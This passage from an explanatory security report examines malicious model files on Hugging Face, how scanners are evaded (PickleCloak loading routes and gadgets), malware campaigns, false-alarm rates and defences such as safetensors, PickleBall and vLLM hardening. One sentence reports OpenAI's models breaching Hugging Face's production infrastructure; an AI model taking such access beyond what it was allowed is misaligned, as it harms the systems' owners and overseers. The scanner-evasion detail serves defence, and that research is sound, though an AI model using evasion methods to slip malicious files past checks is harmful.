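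The policy makes sense for a scanner, because attackers can disguise harmful code as an ordinary part of a model. But it will produce many more warnings than attacks. For example, when Zhao and colleagues searched model files for risky functions, 3,775 of the 3,960 results they list involved a single Python function that looks up an object's properties. They checked how the files used it and found no malicious cases.

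An increase in flags may also come from changes to the scanner. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions capable of running arbitrary code, or less than 1%. The 2025 figure is equivalent to nearly 4% of repositories, but by then Protect AI had expanded what its scanner looked for, partly by adding four detection modules. JFrog, which also scans models on Hugging Face, says its method eliminates 96% of the false positives from the site's existing scanners.

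Hugging Face's own labels suggest fewer serious problems. *DITTO* reports that the site had labelled 21 of 8,859 scanned pickle files "unsafe" (0.24%) and another 2,998 "caution". These labels are warnings, and someone would have to examine even the 21 "unsafe" files to confirm whether they are malicious.

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines what happens to flagged models after publication. It uses 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database as of January 2026, about a third of Protect AI's 2025 figure. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the lower figure shouldn't be read as a fall in attacks.

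The list includes models that are very unlikely to be attacks, such as a tiny model that Hugging Face publishes for automated software tests and YOLO11, an image-recognition model in the repository of its developer, Ultralytics. Blocking every model on the list would therefore block some reputable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) named in the code of 5,040 GitHub projects, and 657 named in applications hosted on Hugging Face. They matched text in the code and didn't run the programs. A program that names a flagged model may never open the flagged file, particularly if the model's repository also has a safetensors copy.

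The study's results are more useful for showing how developers handle downloaded models. The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects and found no recurring pattern of developers verifying a model's origin or removing dangerous content. Some programs turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same call that named the flagged model. If one of these models were malicious, many of the projects would have no safeguards of their own to stop it.

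### Files that researchers confirmed as malicious

Three studies have searched Hugging Face for malicious models and checked what those models do. In the largest, Zhao and colleagues worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They ran their detection system, MalHug, for more than three months on Ant Group's internal copy of Hugging Face, which contained 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets.

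MalHug first takes a model file apart without running it and looks for risky functions. It extracts any embedded code and traces how data moves through it. Code that reads a password and sends it over a network, for example, is more suspicious than code that does only one of these. MalHug also searches for known patterns of malicious code, and experienced researchers review the results by hand.

Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a close relative and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. They also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts, which are Python programs that prepare data in unusual formats. At the time, Hugging Face's dataset library ran loading scripts by default. One of the nine stole passwords and cookies from Chrome, and another sent details of the user's computer to an outside server.

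Malicious scripts were uncommon mainly because few datasets had scripts. Only 6,578 did, and nine of those scripts were malicious, or about one in 730. This rate is much higher than for models, though nine cases are too few for a precise estimate.

Casey and colleagues looked for malicious code in models by loading the models in an isolated container and recording what the software did. Their tool flagged 86 files among 12,973 models, and a manual review confirmed 14 as malicious. The other 72 had only opened and closed a network connection on the same machine.

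Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, tests models during inference as well as loading, and flags a model as malicious only if the model does something observably harmful during the test.

| Study | Models examined | Confirmed malicious | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | 12,973, from March 2024 | 14 | 1 in 930 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991, to July 2024 | 91 | 1 in 7,800 |
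| Ali and Case | 105,000 on Hugging Face, uploaded 25 March to 5 May 2026 | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |

These rates don't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues examined models that had remained on Hugging Face, some for years, so they missed any that the site had already removed. Ali and Case looked at recent uploads, which the site had less time to remove, and their tool supports more formats. Zhao and colleagues found more malicious models and scripts from the first half of 2024 than from earlier periods, and suggest that malicious activity was escalating. But older malicious files had more time to disappear, and the site was growing.

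The counts also shouldn't be added together, because some of the same files may be in both studies. Casey and colleagues printed backdoor code that is nearly identical to code printed by Zhao and colleagues, who collected their models a few months later.

The average rate is also a poor estimate of one user's risk. Someone who downloads a well-known laboratory's model from its official account is probably much safer than someone who picks a model at random. Trying many models from unknown accounts would be riskier than using the official model, but nobody has measured the difference in these studies.

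### How many of the malicious files were real attacks?

Many confirmed malicious files appear to be tests or demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues classed some of their findings as proofs of concept that caused no direct harm. Of the 14 files Casey and colleagues found, three opened a web browser and displayed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The other nine opened a backdoor that gave someone else a command line on the user's machine.

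A model with a backdoor may still be part of an experiment. Zhao and colleagues found ten models from one account that connected to servers in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. The account's owner had labelled the models "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but the connections worked, so anyone who ignored the warning could have lost control of their computer.

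Ali and Case describe at least two of their 41 models as real-world malware. One gave an attacker remote control of the machine and had been on Hugging Face for three days, with 108 downloads, before they detected it. The other collected information about the computer and sent it elsewhere.

They also tested their tool on 84 models that earlier researchers had labelled malicious. Of these, 23 ran successfully without doing anything the tool considered harmful. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt" in harmless places. An attacker could replace such code with something worse, so a hub has good reason to remove these files. But counting them as attacks makes criminals seem more active on model hubs than the evidence supports.

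### Two malware campaigns

In *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, the security company Rapid7 describes several PyTorch files it found on a suspicious Hugging Face account. The files could install a remote-access tool, which is malware that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. When a user loaded one with `torch.load`, the pickle stream ran a command that downloaded and started the malware.

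The malware was built with VShell, a tool designed for authorized security tests but since adopted by criminals and suspected state-backed groups. It contacted its operator through a service that hid the operator's real server. This is stronger evidence of hostile intent than a file that prints a message. But Rapid7 doesn't identify the attacker or name anyone who loaded the files.

Of the three model files whose sizes Rapid7 lists, two are 495 bytes and one is 1.5 kilobytes, so none could contain a useful LLM. Someone looking for a model would have little reason to choose them, and Hugging Face was already displaying a warning. The attacker may have been testing the method or using Hugging Face mainly to store malware for another attack. One of the files downloaded its malware from the same Hugging Face repository, and that traffic might look ordinary to a company that uses the site every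 day.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a second campaign with a much more convincing disguise, a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. The attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script installed malware that stole passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other data.

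The fake repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real people who downloaded the repository or ran the script is unknown.

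HiddenLayer found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories on another account, all uploaded on 24 April 2026. Their names resembled those of popular LLMs, including Qwen and DeepSeek models. Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it in May.

Users had to run the script themselves, so this campaign didn't inject code through a framework API. Using safetensors, `weights_only` or even a perfectly secure model loader would not have stopped it. The campaign shows that attackers who know nothing about how models are stored can still use a model hub to reach people who want the latest LLM.

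### Known victims and exploited flaws

None of the three studies of malicious models counts victims, and neither do Rapid7 and HiddenLayer. Download figures don't show how many people were infected. Some of the 108 downloads of the backdoored model that Ali and Case found may have come from scanners or researchers, and a user with an up-to-date version of PyTorch may have seen an error instead of being infected. Victims may also be hard to identify, because someone whose password is stolen may never connect the theft with a model they tried weeks earlier.

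Attackers have also broken into AI services without needing anyone to download a model, as in the attacks on LiteLLM gateways and the ShadowRay attack on Ray servers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face's production infrastructure through its dataset-processing paths.

There is less evidence that attackers have exploited the flaws in model loaders. CISA found no evidence of exploitation in its early check on PyTorch's 2026 unpickler flaw, and Palo Alto Networks found none in its work on the libraries that used Hydra. Later or undetected attacks remain possible.

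Protect AI says it warned Hugging Face users about models affected by CVE-2025-1550, the first Keras safe-mode flaw, before the flaw became public. These models might have been early attacks, but they could also have been test files, because a participant in Protect AI's own bug bounty programme had reported the flaw.

Neither of the two malware campaigns needed such a flaw, so a company that tracks only CVEs known to be exploited would have had no warning of them.

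## How well do scanners detect malicious models?

Scanners catch most known malicious pickle files but miss many new ones, especially those built to evade them. They also flag harmless models so often that, on a large hub, nearly all alarms are false.

### How a scanner reads a model

A scanner inspects a file without loading it. For a pickle-based model, it first has to find the pickle stream, which may be inside an archive or compressed. It then steps through the opcodes without executing them, notes every function the stream names and compares those names with its lists.

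ModelScan relies mainly on a denylist of dangerous functions. Fickling, another open-source scanner, uses an allowlist of functions its developers consider harmless. PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Hugging Face runs a version of PickleScan that shows users the functions a file names and leaves them to judge any that are on neither list. Hugging Face also uses model scanners from JFrog and Protect AI, along with the general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

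Only a few of Python's own functions directly run code or start programs, but some of the thousands of other functions in its libraries pass the text they receive to one of those few. A malicious file can name one of these wrappers instead, and a scanner will let the file through if the wrapper isn't on its denylist.

An allowlist would catch the wrapper, but it also flags legitimate models that need functions outside the list. Fickling's default allowlist permits only a few built-in functions. In *DITTO*'s tests, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could read.

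Both kinds of list classify a function by its name, although the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. The image-recognition model YOLO11 rebuilds part of its detector with a Python function that looks up an object's properties. An attacker can use the same function to reach dangerous code, so PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flag YOLO11.

Asking users to decide doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues argue that people who see many warnings about harmless models will stop reading them, and that even a careful user can't recognise a dangerous wrapper from its name.

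### PickleCloak

Liu and colleagues built PickleCloak, an analysis tool that looks for weaknesses in both steps of scanning, finding the pickle stream and recognising a dangerous function. They tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan and the online services of Hugging Face and Protect AI.

They first used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to trace how data travels from a library's official loading functions to pickle. They found such routes in NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, NeMo, and TensorFlow with Keras (counted as one library). After checking the code by hand, they counted 22 routes that an attacker could use. The routes differ in how the file stores its pickle stream, for example compressed, in an archive, or in an archive inside another archive. Some depend on obscure saving options, and others on old formats that a library still opens but no longer creates.

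For each route, the researchers made a model that called a function every scanner treats as dangerous. A miss therefore meant the scanner hadn't properly read the stream. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 routes. Protect AI's service did best but handled only three, some of them incompletely.

The researchers also looked for ways to make a scanner fail partway through a file. Scanners use their own code to open models, and this code may stop with an error on a malformed file that PyTorch still loads. The researchers found nine such errors, six of them in a general-purpose ZIP library that the scanners depend on. Seven of the nine worked against all four scanners.

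The researchers searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular packages, NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, for wrappers that denylists had missed. PickleCloak picked out functions whose inputs could reach a dangerous operation, which cut the number of candidates by 78% on average. An LLM then wrote a test for each candidate, and the tool ran the test to check its effect. If the test failed, the LLM used the error message to correct it. This produced 104 working gadgets, and the researchers found 29 more by hand, making 133 in total. About half could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files.

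PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's service missed nearly all the gadgets. Protect AI's service missed 89% and caught about 15. The researchers put each gadget in an ordinary pickle file that every scanner could read, so the misses came from the scanners' lists.

Liu and colleagues looked for functions outside the scanners' denylists, so a high bypass rate was almost guaranteed. The 89% figure shows how easily a determined attacker could find an alternative function. It doesn't measure the share of malicious models that scanners miss in practice, because many real attackers still use the obvious functions.

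### Repairs since the disclosure

Protect AI acknowledged some of the reports and updated its online scanner. Its bug bounty programme had paid Liu and colleagues $6,000 by the time of their preprint, and a total of $12,000 by the time they published the paper at USENIX Security in 2026.

Framework developers disagreed about what needed fixing. Keras 3.9.0 closed one of the routes, but the developers of TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, considered a similar route an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one route in NeMo and postponed a decision on another for a year because it couldn't fix the problem "without rendering the application unusable".

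PickleScan needed a series of repairs:

| Version | What it fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0.27 | A counting error that hid function names from PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner | OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) |
| 0.0.33 | Denylist entries that covered single functions in modules where any function could be dangerous | OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785* (2026) |
| 0.0.33 | A missing wrapper from a popular library, with Tong Liu among those credited | Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting picklescan package, versions [,0.0.33)* (2026) |
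| 1.0.3 | A flaw in how it scanned PyTorch files | Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50469 · Picklescan · Picklescan* (2026) |
| 1.0.4 | Another way around the denylist | AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* |

These repairs helped, but gaps remained. Ali and Case tested PickleScan 1.0.4 on 15 files that each used a different function to run code, and it caught 11. That result slightly overstates its coverage, because the 15 included several well-known dangerous functions. PickleScan also caught three of ten files that tested different loading routes or a scanner error. ModelAudit, a newer scanner, did best among the tools that only read files, catching 14 of the 15 and five of the ten. Pradhan and colleagues found that six of eight scanners now detect one of the published PickleCloak samples. But they report that their own new attack evaded scanners 63% of the time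 and got past PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction.

At least one attacker seems to have used a route from Liu and colleagues' list. The backdoored model that Ali and Case found after three days on Hugging Face was in an old archive format that scanners had failed to read, and none of the site's scanners had detected it. Ali and Case believe this is the first documented use of the technique outside research. A simple check of the file's size would have raised suspicion, because the weight file was only 10 kilobytes, while the model supposedly in the repository had about 300 megabytes of weights.

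### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Digregorio and colleagues tested Hugging Face's scanners with their own exploits for Keras and Skops. They got the company's permission and uploaded the files several weeks after the flaws became public, without trying to disguise them. They also uploaded ordinary Keras models and models with harmless or malicious Lambda layers for comparison:

| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
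|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit for CVE-2025-1550 | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit for CVE-2025-9906 | Suspicious | Stuck in the queue | None |
| Malicious Lambda layer, HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905) | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, `.keras` format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Malicious pickle file with a Skops extension | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
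| Harmless Lambda layer, either format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue | Safe |

PickleScan and ClamAV flagged none of these files. PickleScan reported that the malicious pickle file was "not a pickle" because it identified the file type by its extension. ClamAV looks for general malware and isn't designed to find attacks on model loaders.

Hugging Face's final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This helped catch the exploit for CVE-2025-1550, which only Protect AI detected, using a rule it had added after the flaw became public. But it also meant that one scanner's mistake was enough to label a harmless model "Unsafe". JFrog wrongly reported malicious code in Lambda layers that did nothing.

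Protect AI's rule for Lambda layers seems to have checked whether a layer was present rather than what it did. The rule marked the harmless layer as suspicious in both formats but reported no issue with the malicious one in the `.keras` file.

No scanner supported the Skops format. JFrog returned "Not a model" and Protect AI returned "No issue", which meant only that neither scanner had detected a problem. Hugging Face treated these as clean results and labelled the exploits "Safe". A label such as "Not scanned" would have been more accurate. The difference matters because most people in the researchers' survey felt more comfortable with hubs that scan models.

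The "Unsafe" label can be just as misleading. *DITTO* manually inspected the 21 "Unsafe" pickle files in its sample and found nothing malicious. Most were customised YOLO models.

### Scanner tests from 2026

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other scanners on the 84 malicious models from earlier research and 252 harmless ones:

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models flagged (of 84) | Harmless models flagged (of 252) |
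|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | Denylist and rules for known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Denylist | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches what it does | 47 | 0 |

PickleScan's detection rate here is 94%, but the older samples probably inflate it. When Ali and Case ran the tools on the 41 malicious models they had found among recent uploads, PickleScan caught 56%. ModelScan's rate fell from 89% to 29%, while ModelAudit caught 93%. This test isn't entirely fair to these tools, because ModelShield had found all 41 models and any malicious model it missed wasn't counted. Still, it is a better guide to how scanners handle new malicious uploads than their results on older samples.

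Results also depend on how researchers run a tool. Fickling caught only two of the 84 malicious models in Ali and Case's test because it couldn't read most of the files. In *DITTO*'s test, which reused nearly all of those models, Fickling missed about 1% of the malicious files it could scan. PickleScan flagged 6% of harmless models in Ali and Case's test and 29% in *DITTO*'s, which had a larger and newer sample.

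*DITTO* reports a miss rate of zero for PickleScan, but this leaves out files the scanner couldn't read. These files included seven malicious models that used Liu and colleagues' loading routes. A user who downloaded one would have had no warning, so it makes sense to count them as misses.

*DITTO* proposes a scanner that also considers how a model uses each function. The scanner lets the real framework open the file, then simulates the pickle instructions without making any risky calls. An LLM judges whether the relevant steps look like ordinary model loading. This is close to the analysis Nabeel and Starov proposed for TensorFlow graphs, but *DITTO* includes a large test, in which the scanner caught all 92 malicious models and flagged an average of seven of the 959 harmless ones.

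Those results depend heavily on the LLM. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the original DeepSeek model, the scanner missed 24 of the 92, mostly simple demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The original version raised 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, the LLM's explanation described a harmless model but its verdict was "likely malicious". The scanner resisted the only prompt injection attempted, but one attempt is too small a test to be reassuring.

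*SafePickle* (2026) trains a machine-learning classifier to recognise malicious files instead of using hand-written rules. The classifier caught all nine evasive models in its test. On the older collection that Ali and Case also used, its F1 score was 81%. This score combines the share of malicious models a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. PickleScan scored 88% in Ali and Case's test, so the classifier's advantage may be limited to files designed to evade scanners.

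ModelShield runs each model and records its requests to the operating system, so it doesn't need a list of function names. It flags sequences such as reading a private key and then sending data over a network. This also let it detect the TensorAbuse models, which the other scanners couldn't distinguish from harmless ones. Of its 37 misses, 23 were models that ran without doing anything harmful. Most of the rest contained code that couldn't run on the test machine because it needed missing packages or was written for Windows. Real malware could also escape detection by waiting until the test is over. A typical scan takes 12 seconds, but the researchers limited each file to 5 gigabytes, which would exclude some LLM weight files.

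### Why most alarms are false

Even a scanner with a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a hub has 1,000,000 models and 100 of them are malicious. Its scanner detects 90% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but the proportion of malicious models is close to what large scans have found:

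| | Malicious models | Harmless models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 alarms, 9,999 (99.1%) are false. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to check them all. On average, the reviewer would check 112 flagged models to find one malicious one.

A better detection rate would barely change this. If the scanner caught all 100 malicious models, 99% of its alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, leaving about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones. The rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless models, for half the alarms to be real.

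None of the tests above is large enough to show that a scanner is that accurate. *DITTO*'s rate of 0.7% would produce about 7,000 false alarms in this example. The real number would probably be lower, because the test used only pickle-based models and many models on a hub use safer formats. ModelShield had no false alarms on 252 harmless models, but a tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would get the same result by chance about 8% of the time.

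Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and a manual review confirmed that eight were malicious. The other 557, or 98.6%, were false positives.

ModelShield, a slower tool that a hub could use to check flagged models before a person sees them, detected only five of the eight malicious models in this sample. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their malicious code ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further that the tool classified as harmful. If the hub had cleared every flagged model that passed this second check, those three would have stayed online.

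## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best defence against a malicious weight file is a format that can't express code. For most LLMs this takes almost no extra work, because publishers already offer the weights in safetensors. Operators need other defences for the rest of the repository and for the running server. Researchers have measured few of these, so the case for them rests mostly on how the software works or on advice from the people who maintain it.

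### Weights that can't contain code

According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, the developers' description of the format, a file has three parts:

| Part | Contents | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 bytes | The length of the header | Always a single number |
| Header | Each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, in JSON, with optional text about the model | At most 100 megabytes |
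| The rest | The tensors' raw numbers | No gaps or overlaps between tensors |

If the header describes a 1 × 16 × 256 tensor of 16-bit numbers, the tensor's entry points to 8,192 bytes, two for each of its 4,096 numbers. The loader makes a tensor from those bytes. It never looks up a function by name, so the publisher cannot add an instruction that the loader would follow.

This is a strong design argument, and an outside review supports it. In March 2023, two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week examining the library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none rated high in severity. The reviewers considered the library's memory safety strong but its checks on untrusted data weak.

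The auditors' main concern was that someone could add extra data after the last tensor. One file could then be both a valid safetensors file and a valid Keras archive, with a different model in each format, so a scanner might approve the harmless model while Keras loaded the other one. The developers fixed this, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by EleutherAI, the research group that commissioned the review with Hugging Face and Stability AI. The title is more confident than a week's work can justify, though EleutherAI acknowledges in the post that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

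PyTorch's *Safetensors* says that loading a file in the safetensors format "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That fairly describes the format, but other software may misuse what the loader returns. FlexTok, for example, turned the header's optional text into settings that could call a function chosen by an attacker. The format also doesn't check the numbers in the file, which can therefore contain a backdoored model or values such as infinity that disrupt later calculations. It has no effect on the configuration, chat template or Python files in the same repository.

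The main drawback is that researchers can't store custom code in the file. Most operators don't need to, and their models may load faster. Hugging Face reports that safetensors cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

Older models are harder to secure because they have to be converted first. *PickleBall* counted 4,553 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads that offered only pickle files. Converting a model means opening its pickle file. Dahlgren and colleagues found that the safetensors project's own conversion script did this without any restriction, so a malicious model could run code on the machine converting it. They left the severity undetermined because they didn't know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its hub.

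An operator should convert models on a separate machine that holds no credentials, with `weights_only` enabled, and copy only the resulting safetensors file to the servers. If malicious code in the original file does run, it could still alter the weights during conversion. The new file can't run code when it is loaded, but the model in it may not be the one the publisher advertised.

Even recent LLMs can come with pickle files that aren't needed to run the model, and operators can avoid the risk by not downloading them. *PickleBall* gives examples of fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings.

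### Loaders that permit fewer functions

When a model is available only in pickle format, the next option is to limit which functions the file may call. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting uses the same short allowlist for every model, which makes it secure but inflexible. *PickleBall* checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the default allowlist would block.

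Some library developers turn the protection off. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, did this because their models need functions outside PyTorch's list of allowed functions. Their users then have to rely on scanners, but Hugging Face's scanner displayed a warning for a harmless flair model with more than a million downloads.

PickleBall, the tool that the paper introduces, makes a separate allowlist for each library. It takes advantage of the fact that a library's source code shows what its models should contain. The tool starts with the class that represents the model and works through the code:

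1. If the class specifies a function for rebuilding itself, PickleBall permits that function and adds the types of its arguments to a queue.
2. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
3. PickleBall repeats this for every class in the queue until none are left.

The analysis produces a list of objects that a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. When a file tries to import an object outside the first list, PickleBall supplies an empty substitute that causes an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets many models load even if they contain leftover training data that the analysis didn't predict.

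The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. It blocked all 84 attacks, as did `weights_only`. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for `weights_only`, but the improvement came from only four libraries:

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
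| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 (images) | 63 | 0 | 19 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PickleBall doesn't improve compatibility for operators who use one of the other 11 libraries. A given YOLO model will probably still fail to load, mostly because YOLO models refer to the same code by inconsistent names.

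PickleBall blocked all 84 attacks, which is good evidence that it works against the malicious files people have found so far. This is weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows about PickleBall, because none of the 84 attacks were designed to defeat it. For most of the libraries, PickleBall permitted 61 functions, although the models called only two to four. An attacker might combine some of the permitted functions to do harm. The researchers know of no such attack but don't rule one out.

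PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library, and the analysis only needs repeating when the library changes. It added 1.75% to the median loading time, but this may understate the slowdown because the researchers compared PickleBall with the Python version of pickle, which is slower than the C version. The engineering work is a more important drawback, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them.

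### Limiting what injected code can reach

If an attacker's code runs despite these precautions, the damage depends on what the server process can read, write and connect to. The usual way to limit this access is to run the server in a container, which gives a program its own view of the machine's files, processes and network.

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. GPU drivers work partly inside the kernel, and a container needs access to the driver to use a GPU. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel or the driver may therefore be able to escape the container. If two containers share a GPU, they also rely on the driver and the hardware to keep their data apart. A container doesn't protect anything the operator has connected to it, such as a shared folder, a cloud key or the company's internal network.

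A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape. The operator can assign a whole GPU to it, so the driver runs inside the virtual machine and a flaw in the driver doesn't directly expose the host. The operator still has to trust the GPU's firmware and the software that manages the virtual machines. Virtual machines also take more work to set up and make it harder to share expensive GPUs between services.

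A container protects much better when its permissions are restricted. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, a guide for Intel's model server, shows how to run the container under an ordinary user account with a read-only file system. If outgoing connections are also blocked, all four TensorAbuse attacks should fail, because each has to write a file outside the model or contact the attacker's server. Nobody has published a test of this combination.

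Blocking outgoing connections would also have stopped other attacks. The malicious PyTorch files that Rapid7 found had to download their malware, and the Transformers flaw involving attention kernels depended on fetching a package from a second repository. But engineers then have to copy every model and update to the servers themselves. The block also can't stop an attacker from putting stolen data into the server's ordinary replies, a method Gao and colleagues described.

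The operator should also keep credentials away from the GPU machines, which can be hard. vLLM's *Security* explains that when vLLM uses Ray to run across several machines, it copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers. Operators often store cloud keys and hub tokens in those variables. An operator can list variables that vLLM shouldn't copy, but this is a denylist, so it will miss any secret that someone forgets to add. It is safer to keep secrets out of the environment before vLLM starts.

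### Protecting a running server

The vLLM guide is expert advice, and its main assumption is that operators will put the engine on a network they control. In vLLM, all communication between machines is insecure by default. The PyTorch software it uses for this communication sends messages unencrypted, has no authorization and accepts connections from anywhere. Some ports may be open on every network interface even if the whole deployment runs on one machine.

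vLLM's developers recommend a firewall that blocks every incoming connection except those to the API server, with internal ports open only to trusted machines. For some flaws, this is the only protection offered. OSV's *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* describes a socket that vLLM opened on all network interfaces whenever it ran on several machines. The developers also decided not to fix a flaw in how vLLM's older engine exchanged messages between machines. According to OSV, they considered the fix too invasive for a design that was already off by default, and advised anyone still using it to secure the network.

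Replacing pickle in these messages would protect against attackers who get past the firewall, but the engine's developers have to make that change. They must define a format for every kind of message and make sure that no field can carry a pickled object. The mistake in LMCache was to allow such a field. Operators can help only by choosing an engine and version that include the change.

An API key is a weaker defence than many operators probably expect. vLLM checks the key only on certain web addresses, and it lists others that let anyone who can connect run the model, pause the server or change the model's weights without a key. Even on the protected addresses, a flaw let clients use the API without the key in every version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, according to OSV's *vLLM* (2026).

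The vLLM developers recommend a reverse proxy, a separate program that receives all outside requests before they reach vLLM. The operator lists the few addresses that customers need, and the proxy rejects requests to any others. It can also check logins, which helps when vLLM's own check fails. OpenVINO's developers recommend a reverse proxy too, because their server has no access restrictions of its own.

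Many of the flaws in LLM servers affected optional features, so turning those features off is one of the easiest defences. A company that offers only text chat doesn't need to accept videos, images or tensors from clients. It can also leave vLLM's development mode off, along with the feature that lets clients load new LoRA adapters. vLLM's developers warn against enabling either on a public server. They have also limited the size of images, audio and tensors, but these limits mainly prevent crashes and wouldn't stop a small file that exploits a decoder.

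Operators can easily overlook vLLM's cache directories. vLLM loads files from them without checking whether anyone has changed the files, some of which use formats that can run code. If several teams share a cache folder to save time, anyone who can write to it may be able to run code on every server that uses it.

### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

A repository can change after an engineer has reviewed it. The engineer can avoid loading those changes by pinning a revision, which means requesting one exact commit instead of the newest version. Pinning would have closed the half-second gap in Diffusers, but it may not cover the Python files on the Transformers loading routes that don't retain the commit.

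It is safer to download the whole repository once, review it and load the model only from that copy. The engineer can record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Every server can then check that it has the same files the engineer reviewed. This takes very little effort, although hashing hundreds of gigabytes takes some time. The check does not detect files that were already malicious when the engineer hashed them.

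A digital signature can show who approved the files. The publisher signs them with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker takes over the publisher's Hugging Face account but doesn't have the signing key, any files they replace will fail the check.

A valid signature doesn't mean a model is harmless. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, so the signature is useful only if whoever checks it knows which key belongs to the real publisher. People who downloaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have seen a valid signature from the wrong account. An honest publisher could also sign a model without noticing that someone had inserted code into it, for example during a conversion.

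Digregorio and colleagues mention earlier proposals for protecting the model supply chain with cryptography, but they don't test any. The case for signatures therefore rests on their design rather than on test results. That case is good for tampering during distribution, but much weaker for a model from a stranger, whom a company has no reason to trust.

### Slow updates

Updates fix known flaws, but many users install them late. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out, two versions from 2023 were still popular, while no other release in the 3.x series passed 500,000 downloads.

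Digregorio and colleagues say this suggests slow adoption but doesn't prove it. The two old versions were from the 2.x series, which the public record doesn't list as vulnerable to the first safe-mode flaw, but they lacked later protections, such as applying safe mode to old HDF5 files.

People often have good reasons to delay updates. A new version of PyTorch may fail to load an old model, change a result that a researcher needs to reproduce, or conflict with the inference engine. Operators also have to test each update on GPUs that could otherwise be serving customers. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that developers should make users explicitly turn on insecure old formats, so that supporting the few people who still need them doesn't expose everyone.

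Waiting for a CVE before updating is risky, as the Transformers kernel flaw showed. Updating on a regular schedule, such as monthly with urgent fixes applied sooner, would include fixes that developers release without announcing them.

### The company with two GPU machines

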